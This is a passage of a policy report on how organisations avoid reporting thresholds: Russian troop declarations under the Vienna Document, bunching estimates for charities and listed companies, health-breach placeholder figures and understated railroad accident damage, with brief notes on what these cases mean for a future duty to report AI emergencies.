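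Some gaps between declared and actual numbers may come from an honest reading of the rules. The *ZAPAD 2017 Quick Guide* accuses Russia of leaving naval, air, logistics and railway troops out of its figure for a 2013 exercise. The Vienna Document mainly covers ground forces, so Russia could fairly leave out most sailors and aircrew. Leaving out logistics units is harder to defend, since the 9,000 threshold expressly includes support troops.

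NATO (2017) compared the totals that Russia announced for its main annual exercises with outside estimates. It treated Russia's central and eastern military districts as outside the area that the Vienna Document covers.

| Exercise | Covered area? | Troops announced | Troops estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kavkaz 2008 | Yes | 8,000 | 40,000 |
| Zapad 2009 | Yes | 11,900 | 13,000 |
| Vostok 2010 | No | 20,000 | – |
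| Tsentr 2011 | No | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| Kavkaz 2012 | Yes | 8,000 | – |
| Zapad 2013 | Yes | 11,920 | 90,000 |
| Vostok 2014 | No | 100,000 | 155,000 |
| Tsentr 2015 | No | 95,000 | 100,000–160,000 |
| Kavkaz 2016 | Yes | 12,500 | 120,000 |
| Zapad 2017 | Yes | 12,700 | 60,000–70,000 |

All six announced figures for the covered area are below 13,000, and four are between 11,900 and 12,700. Three of the four figures from elsewhere are much larger. Ten exercises are not many, and the estimates are rough, but it is hard to think of a military reason why exercises would be so much smaller in the west and south, where Russia faces NATO, Ukraine and Georgia.

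There is also some direct evidence that Russia meant to avoid inviting observers. Yuri Netkachev, a Russian general, told a newspaper in 2008 that the figure for that year's Kavkaz exercise was "officially underestimated" for this reason. More often, though, Russia has been open about the larger total. CEPA, an American think tank, notes that Russia claimed 12,800 troops in Belarus for the Zapad exercise of 2021 but put the number in the whole region at around 200,000. Since Russia published both figures, it was treating most of the troops as part of something else rather than hiding them.

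### Exercises without warning

A government that orders a snap exercise, one its troops are not warned about, does not have to notify other states until the troops start. It also does not have to invite observers if the exercise lasts less than 72 hours. A snap exercise with 13,000 troops that lasts a week still requires both notice and observers, although commentators often describe snap exercises as exempt from the Vienna Document.

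The exception is sensible because a commander who wants to know how quickly a division can move can't announce the test six weeks ahead. Rosa-Hernández (2023) reports in *How Russia's retreat from the Vienna Document information exchange undermines European security* that Russia has made this argument. In *Transparency in military exercises and activities*, a Russian statement to the OSCE, Gavrilov (2021) adds that snap exercises also involve units the agreement doesn't cover, such as the navy and strategic missile forces.

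Russia has used the exception often. Its chief of general staff counted 24 large snap exercises by November 2017, and NATO reports that some involved about 150,000 troops. An exercise of that size near Ukraine in February 2014 helped mask the occupation of Crimea. Litzenberger writes that snap exercises often coincide with a declared exercise, which lets Russia put more troops in the field without adding them to the declared total. Jens Stoltenberg, then NATO's secretary general, called snap exercises "a way to not implement the agreements", the International Business Times reported. Other states have little chance of proving evasion in a particular case, because only the government that ordered the exercise knows whether the troops had advance warning.

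### How many troops took part in Zapad-2017

Russia and Belarus hold the Zapad exercise every four years. For September 2017 they declared 12,700 troops, 300 fewer than the 13,000 that would have required observers. About 10,200 were to exercise in Belarus and 2,500 in Russia. They also declared about 250 tanks and 200 artillery pieces, both below the levels that would have required observers. Belarus notified the OSCE. Russia did not, on the grounds that so few of the troops would be on its territory. Russia's ambassador to NATO, Alexander Grushko, told reporters that the exercises would be observed only if they met the threshold, according to the German broadcaster DW.

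Other governments expected far more troops. Before the exercise, Poland estimated 100,000, Lithuania 140,000 and Ukraine 240,000, according to *Zapad-2017*, an analysis by the military researcher Igor Sutyagin for the British think tank RUSI.

Sutyagin made his own estimate of troop numbers from the declared equipment. For the Russian part of the exercise, Moscow had declared 110 tanks, 200 armoured vehicles and 50 artillery pieces. That roughly matches two particular regiments and a reconnaissance battalion, which together have about 4,700 soldiers, not the declared 2,500. Correcting this figure alone raises the total to 14,900, enough to require observers. The method assumes that the units came at full strength, although on paper they have 125 tanks, not 110.

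He estimated that there were 65,000 to 70,000 troops in all, declared and undeclared, including a tank division of about 9,600 soldiers that he believed was on its way to Belarus. NATO later estimated that only about 12,000 troops, including the Belarusians, had exercised in Belarus, so an extra division is unlikely to have been among them.

Estimates made after the exercise were mostly lower than the governments' forecasts. In October 2017, NATO still maintained that nearly 100,000 troops had taken part, according to *NATO Challenges Russia on Scope of War Games* (Nordwall, 2017). By December, NATO's magazine put the number at 60,000 to 70,000. Giles cites an estimate of 45,000 by the analyst Michael Kofman and another of about 48,000, of whom around 23,000 were in the areas officially designated for Zapad. Giles found no visible evidence for the figure of 100,000.

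Grushko replied that NATO was counting all Russian military activity as part of Zapad. Some Western analysts partly agreed. In Business Insider's *Russia just finished the Zapad military exercises that freaked out NATO*, Dmitry Gorenburg said the declared figure was "probably fairly accurate" for Belarus and nearby parts of Russia. He said the trick was that Russia seemed to be holding many other official exercises close by. The commander of the Russian army, Oleg Salyukov, came close to confirming this when he said afterwards that Russia had "displayed only part of the exercise" and that it had taken place on many ranges.

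It seems safe to conclude that Russia had several times the declared 12,700 troops on exercise that month, and that many of them were practising for the same imagined war. It is much less clear whether 13,000 of them were under a single command, which is what the rule depends on, because the declared figure was only 300 below that threshold and the estimates differ by tens of thousands. If the estimate of 23,000 in the official areas is right, at least 13,000 probably were under a single command, but if Gorenburg is right, Russia may have complied with the letter of the agreement.

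### Allied Resolve and the procedure for questions

In early 2022 Russia moved troops into Belarus for a joint exercise called Allied Resolve. The two countries declared that it would not exceed 9,000 troops, so by their account they did not even have to give notice. Taranov (2025), in *Russia and Belarus Decrease Parameters of Zapad-2025 Joint Military Exercise*, estimated the real number from railway traffic. Russia had sent 638 passenger wagons, which at 50 to 72 soldiers each would carry 32,000 to 46,000 Russians. Russia invaded Ukraine, partly from Belarus, on February 24, four days after the exercise was due to end.

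Splitting is a poor explanation for a gap this large. Officials described some of the activity as a readiness check, but even a snap exercise involving 9,000 troops requires notice as soon as it starts. At 50 soldiers per wagon, 9,000 troops would have filled only 180 of the 638 wagons. The declared figure was false unless most of the wagons travelled empty or the troops really were under several unconnected commands.

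The Vienna Document has a procedure for such situations that doesn't depend on a numerical threshold. A state that is worried about another's unusual military activity can ask for an explanation. If the answer is unsatisfactory, it can request a meeting with that state, which other interested states may attend, and either side can call a meeting of all the members. "Unusual" is a standard that backs up the fixed thresholds, roughly as suspicious activity reports back up the cash threshold. But a bank reports a customer from its own records, while the state under suspicion holds the records of its military activity and decides what to disclose.

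Ukraine tried the procedure in spring 2021, when Russian forces were gathering near its border. Russia refused to explain and said it had no obligation to, although it let Swiss inspectors visit two border regions. In January 2022 Latvia asked to inspect Russian forces under a separate rule that requires each state to accept at least three inspections a year. Russia refused because of Covid-19, and then stopped accepting any inspections.

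On February 10 the three Baltic states formally asked Belarus for the number of troops, tanks, artillery pieces and planned flights in the exercise, according to *Vienna Document*, an online encyclopedia article. Russia's ambassador to Belarus, Boris Gryzlov, said on television that the forces were below the notification limit and "therefore there is nothing to worry about". The invasion began two weeks after the Baltic request.

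The procedure did not prevent the war, and it is hard to see how it could have. Rosa-Hernández argues that it still had some value, because it helped Ukraine and NATO countries publicly criticize the build-up and put their suspicions on record. Refusing inspectors is also informative, since a government holding an ordinary exercise of 9,000 troops has little reason to turn them away.

### A smaller Zapad in 2025

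Zapad-2025 was much smaller than earlier Zapad exercises, probably for reasons other than the observer threshold. In October 2024 a Belarusian general said that it would involve more than 13,000 troops, enough to require observers. In May 2025 Belarus announced that it would cut the exercise by almost half and move it away from the western border.

Accounts differ on the original size of the exercise Belarus was halving. The European Leadership Network takes it to be 13,000, and half of that would not even require notice. Taranov gives an earlier plan of 22,000 to 26,000, half of which would be at or just under the threshold for observers.

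Belarus notified the other states and invited observers anyway. Russian diplomat Bushuev (2025) reports in a statement to the OSCE, *Russia's military transparency and NATO countries' provocative military activities*, that officials from 23 countries came, including the United States, Hungary and Türkiye, and that most NATO and EU members ignored the invitation.

Belarus presented the cut as a way to ease tension. Taranov thinks Russia couldn't spare the troops from its war in Ukraine, and the numbers support this. By September 10 he could find only 350 to 500 Russian soldiers in Belarus, fewer than the 2,000 declared. A country trying to hide a large exercise would have no reason to declare more soldiers than it sends.

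However, the observers that Bushuev mentions saw only the Belarusian part of the exercise. Lithuanian intelligence expected about 30,000 troops in total, with 8,000 in Belarus and 22,000 in Russia, which no longer implemented the Vienna Document. LB.ua (2025), a Ukrainian news site, called the invitations "formal compliance" alongside contradictory reports about troop numbers. A host also has more control when observation is voluntary. Earlier in the year, when Belarus still expected to exceed the threshold, it had said that it would not invite Poland, Latvia or Estonia because they had not hosted Belarusian observers.

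### Russia's complaints about NATO

Until it stopped taking part, Russia maintained that it followed every provision of the Vienna Document. Gavrilov told the OSCE in 2021 that Western governments kept complaining about a lack of transparency but had never explained how much information would be enough. He has a point, because the agreement sets a numerical threshold, and a state that stays below it can reasonably ask what else it must do.

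Russia also accuses NATO of splitting exercises. Bushuev claimed that in 2025 NATO was running several exercises near Russia's borders, including in Germany, Poland and Lithuania, under a "single underlying operational concept" and with some 60,000 personnel in total. He added that a Polish deputy defence minister had given a figure of around 30,000 for the exercise in Poland, while Poland had reported about 8,000 to the OSCE. If he quoted both figures correctly, Poland declared a number below the notification threshold when its own minister's figure was well above it.

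Russia's argument for adding up NATO's exercises is that they rehearse one war. NATO makes the same argument about Zapad, so Russia can't consistently accept it for NATO's exercises and reject it for its own. In both cases, the argument is weakened by the fact that exercises can share a concept without being under a single command. The larger Polish figure may also include people whom the agreement doesn't count.

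NATO still has a better record on observers. Western countries declare exercises above 13,000 troops and let others watch them, as they did in 2017 with an American-led exercise of about 25,000. NATO officials told Litzenberger that Russia, which has the largest armed forces in Europe, had put every exercise since 1991 below the 13,000 threshold. Shakirov reports the accusation without disputing it and suggests that Russia could hold one fully observed exercise as a gesture.

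### No prosecutor and no easy amendment

The Vienna Document has no anti-avoidance rule, prosecutor or penalty, so even clear proof that Russia divided an exercise to keep observers away would lead only to criticism. When American courts disagreed about whether splitting deposits was a crime, Congress passed a law against it, but nobody can do the same for the Vienna Document.

Any change needs the consent of all the members, including those that benefit from the loophole. In the 2000s Russia proposed updates, but Western states showed little interest, mainly because Russia had suspended its participation in a separate treaty limiting conventional forces. After 2014, NATO members wanted an update, but Russia refused to discuss one until NATO gave up its policy of "containment". An attempt to reissue the document in 2016 failed for lack of consensus. The drafters of a treaty on reporting AI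 emergencies would face the same difficulty if they chose a poor threshold and needed unanimity to correct it.

At Russia's initiative, the members agreed on one modest repair. Under OSCE's *Vienna Document Plus Decision No. 9/12* (2012), a state that holds no exercise large enough to require notice in a given year must give notice of one major exercise below the threshold. States choose which one "at their own discretion", guided by military significance, so a government can leave out the exercise that others would most want to know about. The decision also does nothing about observers. A rule that added together exercises close to each other in time and place would address splitting more directly, but members would have to agree on what counts as close.

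Without a trustworthy declaration, each state has to rely on its own intelligence. NATO complained after Zapad-2017 that members of the agreement should not have to estimate the size of one another's exercises. Large states can use satellites, while others depend on allies or on public clues such as railway traffic. When an estimate is badly wrong, as the forecast of 240,000 troops was, the country that hid the numbers can mock its neighbours for panicking.

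Russia's incentives differ from those of a depositor who splits cash and wants nobody to notice. Litzenberger suggests that Russia may benefit when others do notice, because uncertainty about its exercises makes it seem more dangerous and may deter its opponents. Giles similarly argues that Russia's silence before Zapad-2017 left Western media to spread alarm on Moscow's behalf.

In 2023 Russia also withheld the yearly data on its armed forces that the Vienna Document requires. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Kremlin refuses to disclose military data to OSCE members* (2023) reported that Russia's envoy blamed the Czech Republic for suspending its commitments towards Russia, and Ukraine for refusing to take part in that year's exchange.

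## How bunching below a cutoff is measured

Russia's announced troop totals cluster just under the threshold for observers, but there are too few of them to rule out coincidence. Researchers with thousands of observations can more easily rule it out by measuring bunching, an unusual concentration of cases just on the favourable side of a cutoff. They compare the number of cases there with the number they would expect if the cutoff did not exist.

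Most of this research concerns companies and charities, because they leave yearly records of their size on both sides of a threshold.

### The bunching estimator

Researchers cannot observe how many cases there would have been near the cutoff without it, so they estimate the number from cases further away. They assume that the cutoff does not affect those cases, and that without it the counts would rise or fall smoothly.

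Marx (2024) describes the standard procedure in *Dynamic Bunching Estimation with Panel Data*. The researcher sorts the observations by size into bins of equal width and counts the number in each. The researcher then sets aside the bins close to the cutoff, where avoidance may have changed the counts, and fits a smooth curve to the rest. The curve is usually a polynomial, an equation that adds up multiples of the size, its square, its cube and so on. Extending the curve across the gap gives a predicted count for each omitted bin.

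In an invented example, firms with annual revenue of $100,000 or more must file a report. A researcher omits the three bins from $90,000 to $120,000.

| Revenue | Actual firms | Predicted firms | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60,000–$69,999 | 140 | 140 | 0 |
| $70,000–$79,999 | 130 | 130 | 0 |
| $80,000–$89,999 | 120 | 120 | 0 |
| $90,000–$99,999 (omitted) | 146 | 110 | +36 |
| $100,000–$109,999 (omitted) | 70 | 100 | −30 |
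| $110,000–$119,999 (omitted) | 84 | 90 | −6 |
| $120,000–$129,999 | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| $130,000–$139,999 | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| $140,000–$149,999 | 60 | 60 | 0 |

Outside the omitted range, the count falls by 10 from each bin to the next, so a straight line fits perfectly. Real data are noisier and usually need a more flexible curve. The two main results are

*excess mass = sum of (actual − predicted) over the omitted bins below the cutoff*

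*missing mass = sum of (predicted − actual) over the omitted bins above the cutoff*

Here the excess mass is 36 firms, and the missing mass is 30 + 6 = 36 firms. The two should match if firms avoid the report only by moving from just above the cutoff to just below it.

Researchers usually do the whole calculation in one regression:

*count in a bin = polynomial in the bin's size + a separate term for each omitted bin + error*

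The separate terms measure how far the bin counts near the cutoff differ from the polynomial, and the sum of the terms for the bins below the cutoff is the excess mass. To check whether the excess could be due to chance, researchers often use a bootstrap, which repeats the estimate on many randomly redrawn versions of the data.

The fitted curve is the weakest part of the method, because two curves can fit equally well outside the omitted range and disagree inside it. *Better Bunching, Nicer Notching* (2021) gives an example with a kink in which the polynomial fits perfectly but yields the wrong prediction and the wrong excess. A kink is a point where a tax rate changes without a jump in the total bill. Notches, where the total bill jumps, are easier to study in principle because they also leave a gap above the cutoff that researchers can measure.

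### How far bunchers move

Avoidance becomes less worthwhile the further a firm is above the cutoff. The marginal buncher is the firm that would do equally well by reporting or by shrinking to the cutoff. If its revenue would otherwise have been δ dollars above the cutoff, and all firms faced the same costs, every firm within δ of the cutoff would move. The excess mass B would then be

*B = ∫ f(x) dx from the cutoff to the cutoff + δ ≈ δ × f(cutoff)*

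where f(x) is the number of firms per dollar that one would expect at revenue x without the rule. Dividing the excess mass by f(cutoff) gives the bunching ratio, an estimate of δ. As *Causal Inference under Kink Bunching* (2024) explains, the excess determines δ only once the researcher knows f(x) in the range that the bunchers left, which again depends on the curve.

In the example, the curve predicts 100 firms in the $10,000 bin just above the cutoff, or one for every $100 of revenue. An excess of 36 firms therefore gives a δ of about $3,600.

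If all firms were alike, there would be no firms between $100,000 and $103,600. In practice this range is rarely empty, because frictions keep some firms where they are, as they did with Pakistan's wage earners. The bunching ratio is then an average that includes firms that would never move. A ratio of $3,600 could mean that every firm would give up as much as $3,600 to avoid the report, or that a fifth would give up as much as $18,000. The table looks more like the second case, because 70 firms remain just above the cutoff and some have moved from above $110,000.

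### Charities that bunch and charities that disappear

American charities are exempt from income tax, but most must file a yearly return with the IRS. Until 2008, those with receipts of up to $100,000 and assets of up to $250,000 could use a short form. The IRS estimated that the short form took 164 hours and the long one 260, mostly because of extra record-keeping. In an earlier paper, *The Cost of Requiring Charities to Report Financial Information* (Marx, 2018), the same economist values 100 extra hours at $13 each, or $1,300 in total. If every charity faced that cost, none should report receipts between $100,000 and $101,300.

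Many charities report receipts in that range, but there is a visible spike just below $100,000. Using returns from 1991 to 2007, Marx gets a bunching ratio of $753 with the standard method, but only $403 with a method that follows each charity from year to year.

One reason for the difference is that charities face the same threshold every year. A charity that keeps its receipts to $99,000 starts the next year from a lower base than it otherwise would have, and may well hold its receipts down again. The spike therefore reflects several years of avoidance. Fewer charities also grow well above the threshold, where the standard method assumes the threshold has no effect.

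The other reason is that some charities avoid the long form by not filing, or by filing late. Of the charities that should have grown to just above $100,000, an estimated 2.6 percent bunched below it and another 8 percent went missing from the data. These figures exclude the charities that would have gone missing anyway. The missing charities were absent for about a year and a half on average, so most probably hadn't closed. If these estimates are right, the spike accounts for only about a quarter of the avoidance.

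Disappearances from the data can also look like bunching when there is none. In a simulation with household incomes, Marx let no household bunch but removed 10 percent of those above a made-up $40,000 cutoff. Using the excess mass, the standard method gave an average bunching ratio of $362 and found a statistically significant effect in 37 percent of the samples. Using the missing mass, it gave an average ratio of $1,023 and found a significant effect in 45 percent. About 5 percent would be expected by chance.

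Marx's alternative compares growth rates. A charity with receipts of $80,000 reaches the $100,000 threshold by growing 25 percent, whereas one with $50,000 has to double. If growth is otherwise similar in the two groups, the share of smaller charities that grow by 25 percent can be used to estimate the share of larger ones that would have done so without the threshold. This assumption is weaker than the standard method's, but it can also fail. In one simulation where growth varied sharply with income, the new method produced false effects in more than 16 percent of samples.

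The share that bunched was 0.5 percent instead of 2.6 percent among charities that had been above the threshold the year before, and so had usually filed the long form already. Much of the burden therefore seems to be the one-time cost of setting up better accounts.

The choice of method matters for policy. Marx calculated that lowering the threshold would have been worthwhile if each additional long form was worth at least $54 to society, while a standard analysis would have put the figure at $753. The gap is large mainly because charities that bunch once are more likely to stay below the threshold later, so a change in the threshold affects many years of reports.

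A Finnish payroll tax gives an even clearer example of effects that build up over time. From 1973 to 2009, firms with more than €50,500 in annual capital depreciation paid a rate about 2.5 percentage points higher than firms below that cutoff. *Policy Thresholds as Growth Barriers* (Jysmä, Benzarti and Harju, 2026) estimates that the higher rate reduced the number of firms above the cutoff by 18 percent. The shortfall extended to firms with depreciation more than eight times the cutoff, far outside the range a bunching study would examine.

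Their explanation starts from a simple model in which firms are either small or large. If a share q of small firms grow past the cutoff each year and a share h of large firms shrink back, the long-run share of large firms is q ÷ (q + h). When both are 10 percent, half of all firms are large. If the cutoff then deters a fifth of the firms that would have crossed it, q falls to 8 percent and the share of large firms falls to 8 ÷ 18, or 44 percent. The researchers used Finland's abolition of the tax to test a fuller version of this model. Their prediction, which used only data from before the change, closely matched firm sizes afterwards.

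### Listed companies at three cutoffs

Several American rules for listed companies depend on public float, the market value of the shares that outsiders hold. The best known, part of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, requires companies with a public float of $75 million or more to have an outside auditor vouch for their internal financial controls.

Dharmapala (2023), in *Estimating Firms' Responses to Securities Regulation Using a Bunching Approach*, collected public float from companies' annual reports for 1993 to 2015. He grouped the observations into $1 million bins and fitted a fifth-order polynomial between $50 million and $150 million, leaving out the range from $66 million to $83 million. For the years from 2003, the curve predicted 1,121 observations between $66 million and $75 million, and the actual count was 151 higher. The predicted number is about 125 per $1 million bin, so the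 bunching ratio is 151 ÷ 125, or about 1.2. This suggests that companies reduced their float by at most around $1.2 million, less than 2 percent of the $75 million threshold, to stay below it.

There was no detectable bunching before 2003 and virtually none after 2009. Dharmapala calls the effect modest and thinks it casts doubt on claims that the rules are very burdensome.

*Regulatory Costs of Being Public* (Ewens, Xiao and Xu, 2022) gives a much larger role to the costs of regulation. The paper studies filings from 1994 to 2018 and adds two cutoffs. Until 2008, companies below $25 million could disclose less about their business and finances. Since 2012, newly listed companies below $700 million have been exempt from the auditor requirement and some other rules. Ewens and colleagues find significant bunching below all three cutoffs while the rules were in force, but none in years without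 the rules or at placebo cutoffs, which are arbitrary values where no rule applies. These checks make it hard to explain the bunching by chance or by a preference for round numbers.

Ewens and colleagues estimate that the rules together cost the median listed company 4.1 percent of its market value. Their study and Dharmapala's mostly agree about the $75 million threshold, although this estimate seems to contradict Dharmapala's findings. Both studies find bunching there, and Ewens and colleagues also find that regulatory costs rose in the first years after Sarbanes-Oxley and then declined. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, a summary of an earlier version of their paper, they estimate that the auditor requirement costs the marginal buncher $122,000 a year. Over time this comes to 0.73 percent of the company's value, a noticeable but not severe cost.

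The 4.1 percent figure covers several rules and depends on more assumptions. Bunching shows how far companies moved, but converting that distance into dollars requires knowing what the move cost them. Ewens and colleagues assume that companies lower their float by replacing shares with debt, and they use other research to estimate the cost of having too much debt. They extrapolate from companies near the cutoffs to all the others.

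Dharmapala declines to make this conversion because he cannot observe what it costs to manage public float. Few companies will bunch if the rule is cheap to follow or if lowering the float is expensive, so a small spike is weak evidence that a rule imposes little burden. He can point to accounting research suggesting that companies can manage their float without prohibitive cost, which makes his reading more plausible. The bunching at all three cutoffs seems well established, but the 4.1 percent figure depends heavily on the cost of debt.

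### Real shrinkage, retiming and misreporting

A company or charity can get below a cutoff by actually shrinking, by moving income into another year, or by reporting a false number. All three produce the same spike below the cutoff, but real shrinkage is an economic cost of the rule, while misreporting also makes the regulator's data wrong.

A change in the IRS threshold for charities helps to show how they stayed below it. The threshold rose from $100,000 to $1 million for 2008, then fell to $500,000 for 2009 and $200,000 after that. Charities with receipts near $500,000 therefore had a reason to stay below that figure only in 2009. If they simply understated their receipts, later years should look normal. If they asked donors to wait until January, receipts in 2010 should be unusually high. If they raised less money, they might remain smaller.

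Marx found that charities near the 2009 threshold of $500,000 were 10.1 percentage points less likely than expected to have receipts above it that year. In later years, after the threshold had moved, they were still about 2 points less likely to be above $500,000, so at least some of them had actually given up growth. But this lasting effect is only about a fifth of the initial one. The rest could be misreporting, retiming or a real but temporary drop in receipts, and Marx acknowledges that the estimates are too imprecise to rule out some misreporting.

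Such a rule change is rare. In Spain, researchers looked for inconsistencies in company accounts instead. A special unit of the Spanish tax authority monitors companies that report more than €6 million in revenue, and it has more auditors per taxpayer than the rest of the authority. Tax rates and filing requirements are the same on both sides of the cutoff, so a company that stays below it avoids only closer scrutiny, which many people also fear will follow from filing a report.

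In *Under the Radar*, Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2015) used accounts from 1995 to 2007 that covered more than 80 percent of registered businesses with revenue between €3 million and €9 million. Companies near the cutoff reduced their reported revenue by €94,000 on average, counting those that did not respond to it. The companies that bunched reduced it by an average of between €276,000 and €520,000, or 4.6 to 8.7 percent of revenue.

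The researchers then compared companies' costs with their revenue. Firms that hold back production to stay below €6 million should be more productive than others of that size, and so should spend unusually little on both materials and wages. Companies just below the cutoff did report low wage bills, but their reported spending on materials was unusually high. Misreporting explains this better, since overstating materials reduces taxable profit and understating wages reduces payroll tax. The comparison can't show how much of the bunching was false reporting, but it makes it unlikely that all of it came from firms holding back production.

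Bunching was also stronger among manufacturers and wholesalers than among shops, restaurants and hotels. Sales to other businesses leave invoices that a tax inspector can compare with the buyer's records, while sales to the public often leave much less evidence. Extra auditors are therefore a bigger threat to a wholesaler than to a restaurant.

Evidence suggests that listed companies respond to cutoffs by changing both their financing and what they report. Ewens and colleagues find that companies near the cutoffs mainly replaced shares with debt, without changing their operations or insiders' holdings. Dharmapala describes a 2016 study by Gao, who independently estimated the public float of 716 companies from 2003 to 2006 and compared the estimates with the companies' reported figures. Companies likely to face higher compliance costs classed more of their shares as belonging to insiders,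 which lowered their reported float. Some of this may be honest, because the definition of an insider leaves room for judgement. Large shareholders usually count as insiders if they own 10 percent of the company, but some companies use 5 percent.

### Spikes that do not show avoidance

Since 2016, multinationals with revenue above a threshold have had to report their activities in each country to tax authorities. These reports are not public. In *Regulatory avoidance responses to private Country-by-Country Reporting*, Hugger compared company revenues in 2010–2014 with those in 2016–2018 and found more companies with revenue between 90 and 100 percent of the threshold in the later period. The estimated excess is 2.7 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The response was stronger among private companies and those that had reduced their taxes more aggressively, as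 expected if they were avoiding the report.

Some companies drop below the threshold for reasons other than avoidance. HTC, a Taiwanese electronics maker, had revenue at 233 percent of the threshold before it sold a large part of its business to Google in 2017, and at 93 percent afterwards. The sale could easily have had other reasons, but from the revenue figures alone it might look like a split made to escape the duty. Such cases do not bias the estimate if they are equally common before and after the rule begins. But because of them, a researcher can detect avoidance in the data as a whole without being able to say which companies did it.

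The result can also depend on the range studied. Hugger notes that an earlier test by Joshi found no significant bunching at the same threshold. Hugger suggests that Joshi's test used too wide a range, since companies bunch very close to the cutoff.

A suspicious number of US health-data breaches are reported as affecting exactly 500 or 501 people, but this spike probably has little to do with avoidance. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) publishes a list of breaches that affect 500 or more people, while smaller ones carry a lighter reporting duty, so an organisation that wanted to stay off the list would report 499.

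In *A Note About 500 Breach "Markers"*, a post for the health-data company Bluesight, Vanwyk (2024) explains that these numbers are often placeholders. An organisation may know that a breach affected at least 500 people but not the total, and HHS tells such organisations to give an estimate and correct it later. By September 12, 2024, 49 of that year's 488 reports gave the placeholder figure.

One of them came from Change Healthcare, a health-technology company that had suffered a cyberattack in February. In July it reported that the breach had affected 500 people, which HHS explained at the time was the minimum for a public listing. In October the company told HHS that it had sent about 100 million notices to affected people. A saved copy of the HHS Office for Civil Rights' list, *Cases Currently Under Investigation*, shows 100,000,000 people next to the original filing date of July 19.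 The total later rose to 190 million, according to NetSec.news' *190 Million Healthcare Records Compromised in Change Healthcare Cyberattack*.

The height of the spike at 500 therefore depends partly on when a researcher downloads the list. A researcher studying avoidance would need to keep old versions of the list, count the placeholders separately and look for an excess below 500.

Placeholders can still mislead the public. At the end of 2023, organisations had not updated 53 of that year's placeholder reports, and 38 of those remained unchanged the following September. Vanwyk also found 36 entries from 2019 to 2022 that still listed 500, nine of them for ransomware attacks. Some organisations may have been happy to leave a low number in place, while others may have been unable to count the victims or forgotten to update the report, but the spike alone doesn't show which explanation applies.

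### Too few events to fit a curve

Cases that would be at the threshold anyway are less of a problem if researchers know how common they are. In *Weak Identification in Bunching Designs*, Huang (2026) includes a known share of such cases in his model and subtracts them before estimating avoidance, but his main concern is what happens when there are very few bunchers.

Researchers usually give an estimate with a 95 percent confidence interval, a range that should contain the true value in 95 percent of samples. Huang shows that the usual formula is unreliable when bunchers are rare. If no bunchers appear in the data, the formula gives an estimate of zero with a margin of error of zero, even though people outside the sample may be avoiding the rule.

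If the expected number of bunchers is λ, the chance of seeing none is about e^(−λ). The interval misses the true value when that happens, so it can contain the true value at most 1 − e^(−λ) of the time. With one expected buncher, that limit is 63 percent instead of the intended 95. Reaching 95 percent requires at least three expected bunchers, and even that does not guarantee it. Huang's theory deals with kinks in taxes rather than reporting thresholds, but a count of zero causes the same problem at both. He proposes an alternative that remains valid for small counts, though its intervals may be too wide to be useful.

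The excess below the $75 million threshold was about 13 percent of the predicted number. Random variation in a count is roughly the square root of the count, so a regulator could clearly detect an excess of that relative size only if the curve predicted at least about 220 events just below the threshold. Stronger avoidance is easier to detect. If it doubled the number of events just below the threshold, a regulator that expected four would see eight, and a count that high would occur by chance only about 5 percent of the time. But the regulator would first need enough events of other sizes to know to expect four.

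Regulators cannot yet use this method to police a duty to report AI emergencies. Events serious enough to count as emergencies should be rare, and a new law has no earlier years of comparable reports to serve as a baseline. Minor incidents may eventually be common enough to study, but only if someone records them. Researchers could look for bunching among charities and listed companies because charities below the IRS threshold still filed a short form, and listed companies state their public float whatever its size. If an AI law requires reports only above its threshold, researchers will have no counts from just below it, where any bunching would be.

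## Understating or reclassifying an event

An organisation can also avoid reporting an event by understating its size or reclassifying it. Both are easiest when the organisation that has to report the event also measures and classifies it.

### Railroad damage

American railroads must report a collision, derailment, fire or similar accident to the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) if the damage costs more than a set amount. FRA's *Monetary Threshold Notice* (2025) puts the threshold for 2026 at $12,600. The total covers damage to trains, signals, track, track structures and roadbed, including labour and the price of new equipment, as FRA (2019) explained in a proposal to change how it calculates the threshold. Railroads report deaths, most injuries and collisions at road crossings whatever the damage.

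Damage to other people's property does not count toward the reporting threshold, according to GAO's *FRA Needs to Correct Deficiencies in Reporting Injuries and Accidents* (1989), an audit of how railroads applied the threshold. If a derailed wagon demolishes a warehouse but hurts nobody and costs the railroad only $9,000 in repairs to its own property, the railroad does not have to report the accident.

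A railroad has to estimate the cost of a derailment, whereas a bank teller can count a deposit. Supervisors make a first estimate at the scene, and a repair shop usually produces a more accurate one within a day or two. The railroad's safety office then decides whether the accident is over the reporting threshold.

The auditors checked 1987 records at CSX, Union Pacific, Amtrak and two regional railroads, one of which had kept too few records to check. The reporting threshold that year was $5,200. Of 532 accidents that the railroads had not reported, 52 were above it. Most unreported accidents are too small to require a report. At Union Pacific, the two divisions examined had reported 51 accidents and left out 40 that they should have reported, so FRA was missing 44 percent of the reportable accidents there.

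The auditors also compared the damage that four of the railroads had reported for 171 accidents with the damage in the railroads' own records.

| Railroad | Damage reported | Damage in the railroad's records | Excess over the reported figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSX | $0.92 million | $1.56 million | 69% |
| Union Pacific | $1.84 million | $2.87 million | 56% |
| Amtrak | $3.73 million | $5.57 million | 49% |
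| Chicago and North Western | $0.34 million | $0.35 million | 4% |
| All four | $6.8 million | $10.3 million | 52% |

If small accidents also cost 52 percent more than first estimated, an accident would have had to cause about $7,900 of damage before its estimate reached the legal threshold of $5,200. This is only a rough guide, because a few expensive accidents may dominate the totals.

Chicago and North Western did better because its safety office waited for the repair shop's figures. Six accidents that seemed to be below the threshold at the scene turned out to be above it, and the railroad reported them. The other three railroads used the estimates from the scene, even though they generally waited the full time allowed, up to 60 days, before filing. For most accidents, the company already had a better figure.

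Injury reports had the same problem. For 156 injuries, the four railroads reported 2,176 lost workdays, while their records showed 8,023. FRA classed an injury as severe if the employee missed at least ten workdays, and used the data to work out how many inspectors it needed. Of the 180 injuries that the auditors reviewed at CSX, Union Pacific and Amtrak, 51 were severe according to FRA's figures, but 90 were severe according to the railroads' records. Chicago and North Western also left out most of the lost workdays, yet it classed all 22 of its severe injuries correctly because it followed up on each injured worker after about 15 days. By then it was usually clear whether the absence would reach ten workdays, even if nobody could say how long it would last.

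### Carelessness and motive

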